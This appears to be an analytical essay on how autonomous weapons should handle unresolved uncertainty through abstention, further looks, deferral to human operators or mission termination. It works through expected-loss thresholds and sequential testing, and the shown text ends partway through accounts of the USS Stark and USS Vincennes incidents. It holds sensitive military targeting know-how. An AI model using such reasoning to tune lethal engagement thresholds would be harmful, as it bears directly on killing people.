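# Abstention, delay and mission termination when an autonomous weapon cannot resolve what it sees

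## Targeting, uncertainty and the four ways to hold back

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose one is circling over a country road, assigned to destroy mobile rocket launchers. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and stays in the air until it finds a target to dive on. Its camera picks up a parked truck. The truck has the length and wheelbase of a launcher and its engine is warm, but a tarpaulin covers the bed where the launch tubes would be. Next to the truck is a shape about a metre high that fits none of the software's categories. It could be a crate of rockets or somebody crouching to change a wheel. The munition has fuel for another twenty minutes.

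Two facts are missing, and either one could make the attack unlawful or disastrous. An unresolved unknown is a fact like these, which would change the targeting decision and which the available evidence does not settle. The truck's mileage is also unknown, but it would not change the decision. A consequential observation is a sensor reading or report on which the lawfulness or outcome of the attack depends, such as a reading that shows whether the low shape gives off body heat.

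Weapons that pick their own targets predate the debate about them. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships use against incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, as the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also counts mines and certain loitering munitions as weapons of this kind. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), militaries typically use such weapons only against targets like missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person supervising. The ICRC also sees those limits loosening, with the weapons being used against more types of target and in more places. Roads are harder than the open sea because the civilians and civilian objects there are numerous and varied. For this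 reason, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), many current loitering munitions reportedly have an operator who must approve each strike. Without that operator, a munition over a road can respond only in the ways its designers and commander set in advance.

### From detection to attack

Armed forces divide targeting into steps in several ways. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six for targets that turn up unexpectedly: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A slightly different division, into five steps, shows more clearly where uncertainty arises.

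Detection is the first step, in which a sensor registers something that stands out from the background, here a warm rectangle on a cold road. Classification assigns the object to a kind, such as truck, car or person. Identification establishes what this particular truck is and whose it is. The decision takes in everything else that bears on an attack, including what stands nearby, what the commander has forbidden and what the law allows. The attack itself comes last. An error at one step carries into the next, and a correct answer at one step can still leave the next uncertain. For example, the object may almost certainly be a truck while its identification as an enemy launcher remains a guess.

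The U.S. Air Force divides identification into three levels. Crews and staff establish whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and then, when possible, its intent, for instance from its course relative to friendly forces. A camera may work well for identifying the platform type but provide almost no evidence of intent.

Militaries call an identification good enough to act on "positive identification". NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* defines it as recognition that comes from observing and analysing a target's characteristics, whether by eye, through electronic emissions, with friend-or-foe systems or by other physical or biometric means. It must give "reasonable certainty" that the object is a valid military objective, and it has two components, function and location. The munition over the road can locate the object to within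 a few metres, but the tarpaulin hides what would show its function.

In a conventional strike on a planned target, positive identification is the last check. Staff officers have already found, studied and approved the target, and the crew confirms that the object in its sights is that target. The users of an autonomous weapon, as Sari explains, specify a category of target beforehand rather than an individual one. For example, they decide that rocket launchers are lawful targets, describe what a launcher looks like to the sensor and set how confident a match must be. After launch, the weapon searches, detects objects, compares them with the description and selects one, which it attacks if the match is good enough.

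Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts air-defence radars, shows the split in a fielded weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari describes how it can fly to an area without prior intelligence on where any radar is, compare the emissions it picks up with a stored library of hostile signatures, and dive on a confirmed match. Humans have decided in advance that active hostile radars are military objectives, but no human has determined that the particular emitter is one. The same gap exists for the truck, and Sari gives a similar example in which knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that a sensor has found a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

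An autonomous weapon carries a description of its targets, called a target profile. *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British disarmament group Article 36, defines it as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Existing profiles use weight (many landmines), the shape of a heat source (some anti-armour munitions), sound (some torpedoes) or radar signature. A profile is always an approximation. A weapon meant to hit launchers responds to a pattern of sensor data that launchers tend to produce, so the things that fit the profile only partly overlap with the things the commander means to hit. Moyes points out that the designer can't remove this mismatch just by making the profile narrower or broader. A very narrow profile misses real targets whose readings are slightly off, and a crude one includes things nobody meant to attack. For example,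 a profile based on the heat of vehicle engines also covers buses.

The low shape beside the truck is a different problem, because it is not a candidate for attack and a profile of rocket launchers contains nothing about it. Unless the designers added a separate condition about what is near a target, the munition could match the truck perfectly and dive without taking the shape into account.

### Where the doubt comes from

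Evidence can be noisy. Camera shake, poor light and drifting smoke can make the truck's measured length jump from frame to frame. Looking longer helps because random errors tend to cancel. If the errors in successive frames are independent, averaging four frames halves the typical error and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. Averaging does not remove haze that blurs every frame in the same way, nor does it correct the readings from a decoy, which may be steady, clear and false. An enemy can also let through a moment of good data on purpose. For this reason, Burak Oktenli, a researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that one clean frame should not cancel thirty seconds of corrupted ones.

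Evidence can also be missing. The tarpaulin hides the tubes, and more pictures from above, however sharp, will show only the tarpaulin. Looking again helps only if the new view can reveal what was hidden, for example if the weapon flies lower and its camera picks up the tubes sticking out at the back. Sometimes someone else has information the weapon lacks. A patrol may have watched farmers load the truck that morning, or a headquarters may hold a list of aid convoys. And sometimes no sensor could supply the missing fact, as when the decision depends on what the driver means to do next.

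The third source of doubt is an out-of-model object, which is an object of a kind the weapon's classifier was never trained or designed to recognise. The low shape may be one, and so may the truck, if it is drilling equipment that was absent from the training pictures. Looking again with the same classifier is close to useless here and can do harm. A classifier that has to choose among the kinds it was trained on will give the drilling rig the label that fits best. If that label is "launcher", twenty clear views of the rig will be counted as twenty pieces of evidence for a launcher. Landmines have a simpler form of the same fault. Moyes gives ten kilograms of pressure as a typical setting for an anti-personnel mine, and a goat can exert that much as well as a soldier can. A person who recognises drilling rigs can help, as can a second sensor whose output does not depend on naming the object.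 A heat camera, for example, might show that the low shape is at body temperature without identifying it.

These sources of uncertainty mix, and a single confidence score does not separate them. A score of 60 per cent may mean that the image is poor, that half the object is hidden, or that the object resembles a launcher in some respects but is not one. Each case calls for a different response.

### Four responses

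Abstention means declining to attack a particular object while the mission continues. The munition leaves the truck alone and searches the next stretch of road. Harpy already has a similar built-in response, breaking off its attack if the radar stops emitting. Of the four responses, abstention is the least technically demanding. The weapon needs a condition for leaving an object alone and, if the dive has begun, enough height and control to pull out. Sari considers a version in which the weapon disengages whenever an attack would require a judgement beyond its abilities, and finds that this version needs the least technically but is noticeably less useful. Such a weapon might seldom attack anything on a busy road.

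Further observation means using time or resources to collect new evidence before deciding. For example, the munition might make a second, lower pass from behind the truck. Loitering munitions are in a sense built for this, since Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* describes their premise as a missile that gains accuracy by slowing down. But a second pass requires fuel and a sensor that can distinguish between the two possibilities. It also works only if the truck stays where it is and the enemy doesn't shoot the munition down first. When the extra sensor belongs to another aircraft, someone has to divert it from other work, which the U.S. Air Force treats as a decision for commanders or operations staff.

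Delay means postponing the attack until circumstances change or someone else supplies an answer. The munition might follow the truck until it drives away from the low shape, so that one of the two unknowns no longer matters. Or it might use deferral, which means passing the decision to a human, by sending its pictures to an operator and waiting. Any delay requires the weapon to keep track of the object, and if it loses track, it may have to find and identify the truck all over again. Deferral also requires a working radio link, an operator with attention to spare, and pictures good enough for the operator to see something the software missed. An operator who receives only the label "launcher, 60 per cent" has no basis for a decision. Sari objects that bringing a human back in slows the process so much that it defeats the purpose of the weapon. That objection is persuasive for a gun facing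 a missile seconds away, but much less so for a munition with twenty minutes of fuel above a parked truck.

Mission termination ends the weapon's authority to attack anything, by recall, disarming or self-destruction. It fits cases where the doubt is about the weapon more than about any one object. If jamming has put the munition's satellite position out by several kilometres, it may be over the wrong road, which makes every vehicle it detects a doubtful target. Termination by command requires a communications link. Without one, the weapon needs an onboard rule, such as a time limit or a boundary, and a mechanism that reliably makes the warhead safe. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) includes limits on time and area, deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the controls that such weapons need, because the user does not know in advance what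 will trigger them, or when and where.

Each of these responses leaves a weapon in the air, still carrying its warhead. What it does next, whether circling, returning or disarming, is its fallback state, and how good the response is depends on that fallback. Oktenli proposes that designers settle this before the mission, so that a munition that has lost permission to attack could keep permission to navigate, continue sensing, hold a track, relay data or fly back to a designated area. The options depend on the machine. A mine with a dead fuse can lie inert for years, but an aircraft with no means of landing has to come down somewhere within its twenty minutes of flight, and self-destruction above a village is not obviously safer than an attack on a truck outside it that may not be a valid target.

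### Holding back as a decision

Not firing can also cause harm. If the truck is a launcher, it may fire its rockets at a town or disappear into a barn while the munition circles. This is a missed engagement, a failure to attack a real target or threat. Missed engagements can harm people, as can false engagements, which are attacks on something that is not a lawful or intended target. The U.S. Air Force tells commanders to balance the dangers of a hurried strike against those of not attacking in time, which include harm to friendly forces. When a missile is approaching a ship, waiting for certainty before firing the ship's gun may mean the ship is hit.

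An enemy who knows that a weapon holds back when its evidence is poor has a reason to keep the evidence poor. Continuous jamming could turn a stretch of road into a sanctuary. Oktenli answers that the enemy is attacking the sensors and links anyway, and that giving the weapon full permission to fire on bad evidence does not defeat the jamming. This is right, but it leaves the sanctuary in place and shows only that firing on bad evidence is a poor way to remove it.

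Still, the two errors differ in that an attack rules out every other option, while a munition that waits can attack later as long as the fuel, the track and the target last. The value of waiting depends on how likely another look is to change the decision and on how bad each error would be.

A weapon whose software has only two outputs, "target" and "not target", never makes that comparison. In Article 36's account, the weapon uses force when its readings match the profile and not otherwise. An empty road, a school bus in plain view, a half-hidden launcher and an object that nobody has ever photographed all come out as "not target", so the munition flies past all four. It has abstained each time, though a second look or a call to an operator might have been very valuable for the launcher and the unfamiliar object. It also attacks a truck that barely matches the profile just as it attacks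 one that matches in every detail.

According to *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on intelligence and the law of war, human intelligence analysts should give the person deciding on an attack the remaining uncertainties and possible alternative explanations along with their conclusions. A classifier that outputs only a label leaves out both. The doubt remains, but someone decided how to handle it before launch by choosing the confidence level at which "not target" becomes "target". That threshold then applies to every truck the munition flies over, whatever is beside it.

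## A worked model of when doubt should change the decision

Designers and commanders can derive that threshold from the harm each error would do. Let p be the probability that the truck is a launcher, F the loss from a false engagement and M the loss from a missed one. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of F to M matters, and a correct decision costs nothing. An attack is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss, meaning the average over many such cases, is (1 − p)F. Leaving the truck alone is wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is pM. Attacking is better only when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to

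p > F/(F + M).

The right-hand side is the engagement threshold. Suppose F is 100 and M is 10, which makes destroying a farmer's truck ten times as bad as letting a launcher go. The threshold is then 100/110, or 0.909. If the munition estimates p at 0.8, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 from attacking and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from abstaining. It should abstain, even though the truck is probably a launcher.

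Under the same formula, firing can be the better choice even when the evidence is weak. For a ship's gun facing what may be a missile, M might be 1,000 and F still 100, which lowers the threshold to 0.091.

The low shape beside the truck adds a separate term to the expected loss of any attack. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the shape is a person, whose death would also count as 100, that term is 10. Even if the truck is certainly a launcher, attacking it then gains nothing, because the expected loss is 10 whether the munition attacks or leaves it alone. Better pictures of the truck would not help at this point, though a better picture of the shape might be very useful.

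### What another look is worth

Set the shape aside and go back to p = 0.8. The munition can make one more pass with a sensor that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, for launchers and ordinary trucks alike. Four outcomes are possible:

- A launcher that reads "target": 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
- A launcher that reads "not target": 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- An ordinary truck that reads "target": 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.
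- An ordinary truck that reads "not target": 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

After a "target" reading, p is 0.72/0.74, or 0.973, which is above the threshold, so the munition attacks. After "not target", p is 0.08/0.26, or 0.308, so it abstains. It now attacks a non-target 2 per cent of the time and misses a target 8 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 + 0.08 × 10 = 2.8. Without the look, the lowest expected loss it could achieve was 8. The look is therefore worth taking if the delay adds less than 5.2 units of loss, counting fuel, exposure to enemy fire and time taken from other targets.

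The risk that the truck drives off does not count against looking here, because the munition would not have attacked it anyway. That risk matters when the evidence already favours attack. At p = 0.95, an immediate attack has an expected loss of 5, and a look would cut this to 1.45 if the truck stayed put. Looking still lowers the expected loss unless the chance of losing the truck in the meantime exceeds about 44 per cent.

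If a sensor is right only half the time, its reading leaves p at 0.8, the munition still abstains, and the look has no value. A somewhat informative look can also have no value. If the sensor is right 70 per cent of the time, a "target" reading raises p only to 0.903, just short of the threshold, so neither reading changes the decision. But if two such looks both give a "target" reading and their errors are independent, p reaches 0.956 and an attack is justified. Planning for two looks reduces the expected loss from 8 to 5.9.

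A weapon that considers only one look at a time would miss this. *When Is Information Sufficient for Action* (Atkinson, Kress and Lange, 2016) tests a similar shortcut in a related problem, in which a searcher receives tips about where a target is hiding and must raid one place before the target attacks or escapes, as in the hunt for Osama bin Laden. Across 84,000 scenarios with three hiding places, a searcher who compared raiding now with waiting for exactly one more tip came within 1 per cent of the best possible policy on average. The shortcut did worst when the danger was small and slow to arrive, because the searcher could then reasonably wait for several tips and one was too few to help. The tips arrive at random from informants and intercepts, and the model excludes scheduled sensor readings, so the 1 per cent figure may not carry over to a munition that chooses when to look.

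Atkinson and colleagues also found that a more reliable source justifies waiting longer, since its next report is worth more. With more than two possible hiding places, no single probability threshold determines when to raid. In one of their examples, the searcher should raid when the most likely place has a probability of 0.316, but wait in another case where it has 0.366. In the second case, another place is equally likely, and the next tip may well make one more likely than the other. A weapon that keeps only its top score discards the information about the other place.

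### Objects outside the model

So far the truck has been either a launcher or an ordinary truck of a familiar kind. Suppose p is 0.973 after the "target" reading, but there is still a 10 per cent chance that the object is a non-target of an unknown kind, such as the drilling rig that was missing from the training pictures. The 0.973 then applies only to the other 90 per cent of cases, so the probability of a launcher is 0.9 × 0.973, or 0.876. That is below the 0.909 threshold, so the decision returns to abstention.

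| What the munition has | Probability of a launcher | Expected loss if it attacks | Expected loss if it abstains | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence only | 0.800 | 20.0 | 8.0 | Abstain |
| A "target" reading | 0.973 | 2.7 | 9.7 | Attack |
| A "not target" reading | 0.308 | 69.2 | 3.1 | Abstain |
| A "target" reading and a 10% chance of an unknown kind | 0.876 | 12.4 | 8.8 | Abstain |

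Anything above 6.6 per cent flips the decision, so ten per cent is more than enough. More readings from the same classifier may not reverse it. If the classifier labels the rig "target" as often as it does a launcher, further readings rule out ordinary trucks but don't change the ratio of launchers to rigs. The probability of a launcher then rises towards a limit of 0.898, which is below the threshold.

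Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, separates "ambiguity abstention", where a case falls between known categories, from "outlier abstention", where it resembles none of them. A weapon needs both. At p = 0.8 the doubt is ambiguity, and another look removes most of it, but more looks do not remove the doubt about the rig. A designer therefore has to estimate the 10 per cent separately, which is hard because, by definition, nobody has a sample of the unknown kinds.

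### When to hand over and when to stop looking

The comparison so far has had two outcomes, attack or leave alone. In pattern recognition, the standard way to add a third is a rule from Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which lets a classifier reject a case, or decline to label it, for a fixed penalty. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states that the classifier should reject whenever the expected loss of its best label exceeds that penalty.

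For the munition, leaving the truck alone corresponds to the label "not target", so rejecting is closer to deferral, for example sending the pictures to an operator. Say deferral has an expected loss of 4 units, including the operator's time and occasional mistakes. The expected loss from leaving the truck alone exceeds 4 once p is above 0.4, and the expected loss from attacking exceeds 4 until p reaches 0.96. So the munition flies on below 0.4, attacks above 0.96 and asks the operator in between. Having an operator available raises the threshold for attacking from 0.909 to 0.96. If the expected loss from asking is more than 9.1 units, the munition never asks, because either attacking or flying on always has a lower expected loss.

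Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

When the third option is to look again, there must be a rule for when to stop looking. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis faced this problem during the Second World War as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. According to Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, it led the statistician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. Wald published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

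Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the tester decide after each observation whether to stop, whereas an ordinary test fixes the number of observations in advance. It keeps a running likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the readings so far are if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test*, the tester chooses two limits, stops and accepts one hypothesis if the ratio reaches the upper limit or the other if it reaches the lower, and otherwise takes another observation. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

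With the 90 per cent sensor, each "target" reading multiplies the ratio by nine and each "not target" reading divides it by nine. The best limits depend on how much each look adds to the loss. If each adds 1 unit, the munition should keep looking until one kind of reading outnumbers the other by two, then attack if "target" leads and fly on if "not target" does. This takes 2.4 looks on average and brings the total expected loss, looks included, to 2.8. At 3 units per look, the munition should act on the first reading, and above 5.2 it should not look at all. Wald's test has no deadline, but a munition with twenty minutes of fuel must decide with the evidence it has as the fuel runs down. If p is 0.8 at that point, it should abstain.

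### Looks that share a fault

Multiplying the odds by nine for each "target" reading is valid only if errors are independent from one look to the next. Two "target" readings in a row would then take the odds on a launcher from 4 to 1 up to 324 to 1, a probability of 0.997. But suppose this sensor misreads one ordinary truck in twenty as a target every time, perhaps because a load of pipes under a tarpaulin has the same outline as launch tubes on every pass. An ordinary truck then has at least a 5 per cent chance of producing an unbroken run of "target" readings, however long the run is. Such a run is at most twenty times as likely with a launcher as without one, so the odds can never exceed 80 to 1, a probability of 0.988.

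With F at 100, that is still enough to attack. With F at 1,000, the threshold is 0.990, which no number of passes will reach. A munition that wrongly treats its looks as independent would attack after the second. Atkinson and colleagues reach the same conclusion about informants, whose later tips are worth less when a single source produces a stream of correlated ones. Evidence that fails for different reasons, such as a radar return or a report from a patrol, can raise the probability beyond what repeated passes can reach.

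A fault in the weapon correlates its errors across different trucks, as well as across repeated looks at the same truck. If a damaged camera gives the munition a 1 per cent chance of a false engagement each time it meets a vehicle, one encounter carries an expected loss of 1 unit, which looks tolerable. Over 50 encounters, the chance of no false engagement is 0.99^50, or 0.605, so the chance of at least one is 39.5 per cent and the expected loss is at least 39.5 units.

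Case-by-case abstention is a poor defence against a damaged camera, because the munition decides whether to abstain using a probability that depends partly on that camera's images. It may assign an ordinary truck a 0.97 probability of being a target, which is above the threshold for attack, and so attack it.

The loss from terminating the mission is at most the 10 units that destroying a launcher is worth, plus any harm done by the fallback state. If the fallback is harmless, the munition should end its mission once the probability of such a fault exceeds about 10/39.5, or 25 per cent. The threshold is lower if the munition had only a modest chance of finding a launcher. One failed self-check can be enough to pass the 25 per cent threshold. Suppose that 2 per cent of munitions develop the fault, and that 90 per cent of faulty munitions and 5 per cent of sound ones fail the check. A failed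 check then raises the probability of a fault from 2 to 27 per cent.

Fifty munitions with the same defective software, each meeting one vehicle, also have a 39.5 per cent chance of at least one false engagement among them. Recalling only the munition that showed the defect leaves the other 49 flying with the same software.

### A whole mission

A mission can involve many decisions about single trucks, made with limited time and ammunition. *Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions* (Berman, 2006), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, models a drone that visits a list of suspicious sites, classifies the object at each and then fires or moves on. The drone has a human operator, but the trade-off between time and accuracy also applies to an autonomous weapon. The operator has a limited time to classify each object. If that time runs out without an answer,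 the operator applies an engagement threshold. If the estimated probability of a valuable target exceeds the threshold, the operator follows a "greedy" rule and fires. Otherwise, the operator follows a "cautious" rule and moves on.

In the first scenario, a pickup truck has just launched a rocket and will reach a hiding place within three minutes by one of five routes through farmland on the edge of a town. The drone has four missiles, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying what it is fired at. A skilled operator who takes up to a minute per object and covers four routes has a 0.61 or 0.62 probability of destroying the launcher, depending on the rule. Firing at one object on each of four routes, without classifying anything, gives 0.64. Berman found a better plan, which gives 0.72 by allowing up to 43 seconds per object, covering all five routes and using the cautious rule. It uses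 the full three minutes on average and assumes that the shorter limit does not fluster the operator.

The second scenario has eight vehicles, six of which belong to an air-defence battery. With eight missiles, classifying first kills about 75 per cent of the real targets, while firing at everything kills 80 per cent. With only four missiles and less time, firing without classifying kills 40 per cent, and a well-chosen plan with classification does better. In these results, classification is worth the time mainly because it saves missiles.

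The rule for undecided cases can matter more than the operator's skill at deciding. Under the greedy rule, the weapon fires if the operator runs out of time. In a version of the model with twelve missiles and a two-minute limit, a hesitant operator under this rule kills 90 per cent of the targets, against 81 per cent for one who usually decides in time. This is because the hesitant operator often runs out of time and most of the vehicles are real targets.

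Berman scores a mission by the share of targets killed, the missiles used, the engagements completed and the time taken. Berman acknowledges that firing without classifying causes more collateral damage, but none of these measures counts it. In the farmland scenario, the plan without classification attacks an average of 3.2 objects that are not the launcher. The one-minute plan with the cautious rule attacks about 0.6, since Berman assumes that the skilled operator mistakes 19 per cent of worthless objects for targets. At F = 100 and M = 10, the expected loss is about 324 for the first plan, about 65 for the second and 10 for keeping the drone at home, so including F makes staying home the best option. Only about half the objects that the careful operator decides to fire at are the launcher, far short of the 0.909 probability that these values require. The accuracy figures are assumptions,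 so these results don't measure how real crews perform, but they show that a model without F can rank indiscriminate fire above careful fire.

### Who sets the losses

F and M are choices, and most of the dispute about a model like this concerns who makes them. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) caps the probability of a false attack instead of assigning it a penalty, and "the designer or mission planner" sets the cap. The modelled munition sweeps an area that holds one target and, on average, 25 false ones. Without a cap, the best constant sensor setting attacks the target with probability 0.535 and a false target with probability 0.318. Capping the probability of a false attack at 0.2 lowers the probability of attacking the target to 0.483.

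Choosing a cap implicitly weighs the two errors against each other. By Kish and colleagues' formulas, loosening the sensor slightly beyond the 0.2 cap would add about as many false attacks as real ones, so whoever picks 0.2 is treating a false attack and a missed target as roughly equally bad. Someone who thinks a false attack is ten times as bad would find no setting worth using, because even at the strictest one, a "target" report early in the sweep is right only 80 per cent of the time.

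Atkinson and colleagues make no assumption about the ratio between the cost of raiding the wrong place and the cost of an attack. The first cost combines collateral damage, lost intelligence assets and political consequences in one number. The mathematics is sound whatever the ratio, but a user must still decide how many bystander deaths count as much as the loss of one informant.

There are serious objections to putting lives on one scale. Doing so treats people as interchangeable, even though the farmer on the road bears the risk of a false engagement and the people whom the launcher threatens bear the risk of a missed one. Many people also believe that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent an enemy from doing so. The model can accommodate that view with a higher F, but not the stricter view that no benefit elsewhere justifies any risk of killing the wrong person. The stricter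 view would require an infinite F and therefore a threshold of 1, which no real sensor reaches.

Any weapon that attacks under uncertainty has a built-in ratio between how bad a false engagement is (F) and how bad a missed one is (M), even if nobody wrote it down. A designer who sets the confidence level at 60 per cent because it performed well in trials has treated a false engagement as one and a half times as bad as a missed one. Stating the ratio lets other people object to it, which seems better than leaving it implicit in the software. One ratio for a whole mission is also too crude. F should be higher when the object might be a bus, and M should be higher when a launcher is about to fire. If the weapon cannot tell which situation it is in, its designers have to deal with that uncertainty too.

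The disagreement may also matter less often than it appears. At p = 0.8 the odds on a launcher are 4 to 1, so attacking makes sense only to someone who puts F below four times M. Someone who puts F at ten times M and someone who puts it at fifty times would both abstain. After the "target" reading the odds are 36 to 1, so the first would attack and the second would not. Before launch, a commander can work out the odds at which each person's decision would change and concentrate the argument on those cases.

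### When no probability is credible

Sometimes nobody can defend a figure for p, perhaps because the weapon is in a new theatre or the enemy is using a new kind of decoy. One response is to drop probabilities and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, but then the evidence has no influence on the decision. With F = 100 and M = 10, the worst result of attacking is 100 and the worst result of abstaining is 10, so the munition abstains. It still abstains after ten clear pictures of launch tubes, because a mistake remains possible, and so it never attacks anything. On the ship, where M is 1,000, the same rule means firing at every contact, including those that are almost certainly airliners.

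The rule's answer also depends on which outcomes the planner thinks to include. If the launcher might hit a crowded school, the worst result of abstaining is no longer 10. If self-destruction might kill someone below, ending the mission has a terrible worst case as well. Once every option has a terrible worst case, the rule either returns a tie or favours the option whose worst case the planner happened to describe as least severe.

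A compromise is to replace the single probability with a range and apply the worst-case rule within it. Suppose the evidence supports anything from 0.7 to 0.95. The expected loss is then up to 30 from attacking and up to 9.5 from abstaining, so the munition abstains. If a second sensor narrows the range to between 0.92 and 0.99, the expected loss is at most 8 from attacking and up to 9.9 from abstaining, so it attacks. Evidence can again affect the decision, and a look that narrows the range is useful even if the midpoint stays the same. But someone has to choose the range, and a cautious designer who lowers the bottom of the second range from 0.92 to 0.90 would make the munition abstain.

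## Two warships that misjudged an aircraft, USS Stark (1987) and USS Vincennes (1988)

The ship's gun in the model had an engagement threshold of only 0.091 because the invented loss from a missed engagement was so large. Between them, the crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf made both kinds of error. On 17 May 1987 the crew of USS Stark held fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached, and its missiles killed 37 of them. On 3 July 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes fired on an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. People made both decisions, so neither case tests an autonomous weapon, but such a weapon would face the same problem when something is approaching fast, its intent is unknown and waiting may lead to the loss of the ship.

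### Stark

Iran and Iraq were at war and were attacking shipping in the Gulf. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi pilots had flown 330 anti-ship missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. American officers considered Iraq practically an ally. So an attack on an American warship by any one Iraqi aircraft looked very unlikely, though 330 missions without such an attack are consistent with a risk of nearly 1 per cent per mission.

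Stark, a frigate, was on radar watch in international waters. At about 20:00 local time, an American radar plane reported tracking an Iraqi Mirage, a fighter that can carry Exocet anti-ship missiles, about 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from the ship. At 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, stopped in the combat information centre, where the crew follows radar tracks and controls weapons, and told the officer in charge to watch the Mirage closely.

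Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated the attack. His report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with the opinions blacked out, includes a timeline of what followed. The crew picked up the Mirage on their own radar at 20:58, about when Brindel left the bridge for his cabin. At 21:02 a radar operator told the officer in charge, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, that the Mirage would pass within four miles of the ship. A minute later, with the Mirage 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to radio the standard warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait." The crew expected the fighter to fly past and were preparing to collect data for the report they would have to file about it.

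At 21:05 the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. At 21:07 its pilot fired the first Exocet. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and took it for something on the surface. Moncrief now saw that the Mirage had turned. He tried to reach the captain in his cabin, got no answer, and ordered the warnings. Both went out by radio at 21:08, when the first missile was already in flight. It hit at 21:09, and the second hit less than half a minute later.

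Few of the ship's defences were ready. Its Phalanx gun stayed on standby throughout. The gun's operator had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and had not come back. Nobody was manning the weapons control officer's post, and the ensign who went to fill it at 21:07 found the ship's second-in-command sitting there, having come in to discuss administrative matters. Only seconds before the first hit, a sailor armed the launchers for chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar. The crew did not turn the ship to give its weapons a clear field of fire, and did not fire any of them.

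Sharp put most of the blame on the officers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, the investigators charged Brindel with "laxness" and concluded that the ship's weapons, properly used, could have defended it before the first hit. The Naval Institute puts more weight on the mood of the whole force, whose commanders worried about mines and political embarrassment, including from shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft. Fear of shooting down a friendly aircraft could explain why Moncrief did not fire, but it doesn't explain the radio silence well, because an officer with that fear has good reason to call the aircraft early, and calling harms nobody.

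The crew of another American ship, USS Coontz, had shown this three days before. When a Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for an answer, they turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, but the pilot never turned towards them.

The Iraqi pilot also made an error. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* (1987), the pilot fired in darkness on radar alone, believing the ship was inside a war zone and therefore Iranian or helping Iran. The 37 deaths followed from the pilot's mistaken attack and the crew's failure to engage. The pilot's superiors said the pilot heard no warnings, but even a pilot who heard them could not have recalled the first missile.

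### Vincennes

USS Vincennes was a cruiser with Aegis, a computerised system that combines radar, displays and missiles. On the morning of 3 July 1988 its crew were in a gun battle with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz, after one of the boats had fired on the ship's helicopter. At 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the next seven minutes from testimony and the ship's data tapes.

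The first serious mistake concerned the airliner's transponder, a radio that answers an electronic query with a code. Flight 655 answered in Mode III, which civil aircraft use and military aircraft can also use. At about 06:50 the officer responsible for identification saw a Mode II code, which is military and which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14. According to Fogarty, this officer had selected the airliner's track at take-off, but the zone in which the equipment picked up replies did not move with the track. It stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there may have answered, as the weather that morning was carrying radio signals unusually far. Nobody has confirmed which aircraft sent the Mode II code, but the tapes show only Mode III from Flight 655.

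A second operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the transponder again and got only Mode III. This was the right kind of check, and the result contradicted the F-14 label, but the coordinator kept believing the label.

American ships broadcast nine challenges to the aircraft, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international one, but nobody answered. At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the Vincennes crew told their task force commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, provided they warned it first. An officer who had noticed the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

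Rogers did not fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, although his air-warfare adviser had asked to. The ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft that would confirm it was a fighter. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was losing altitude. Rogers gave the order to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. The aircraft was about ten miles away when the ship launched its missiles.

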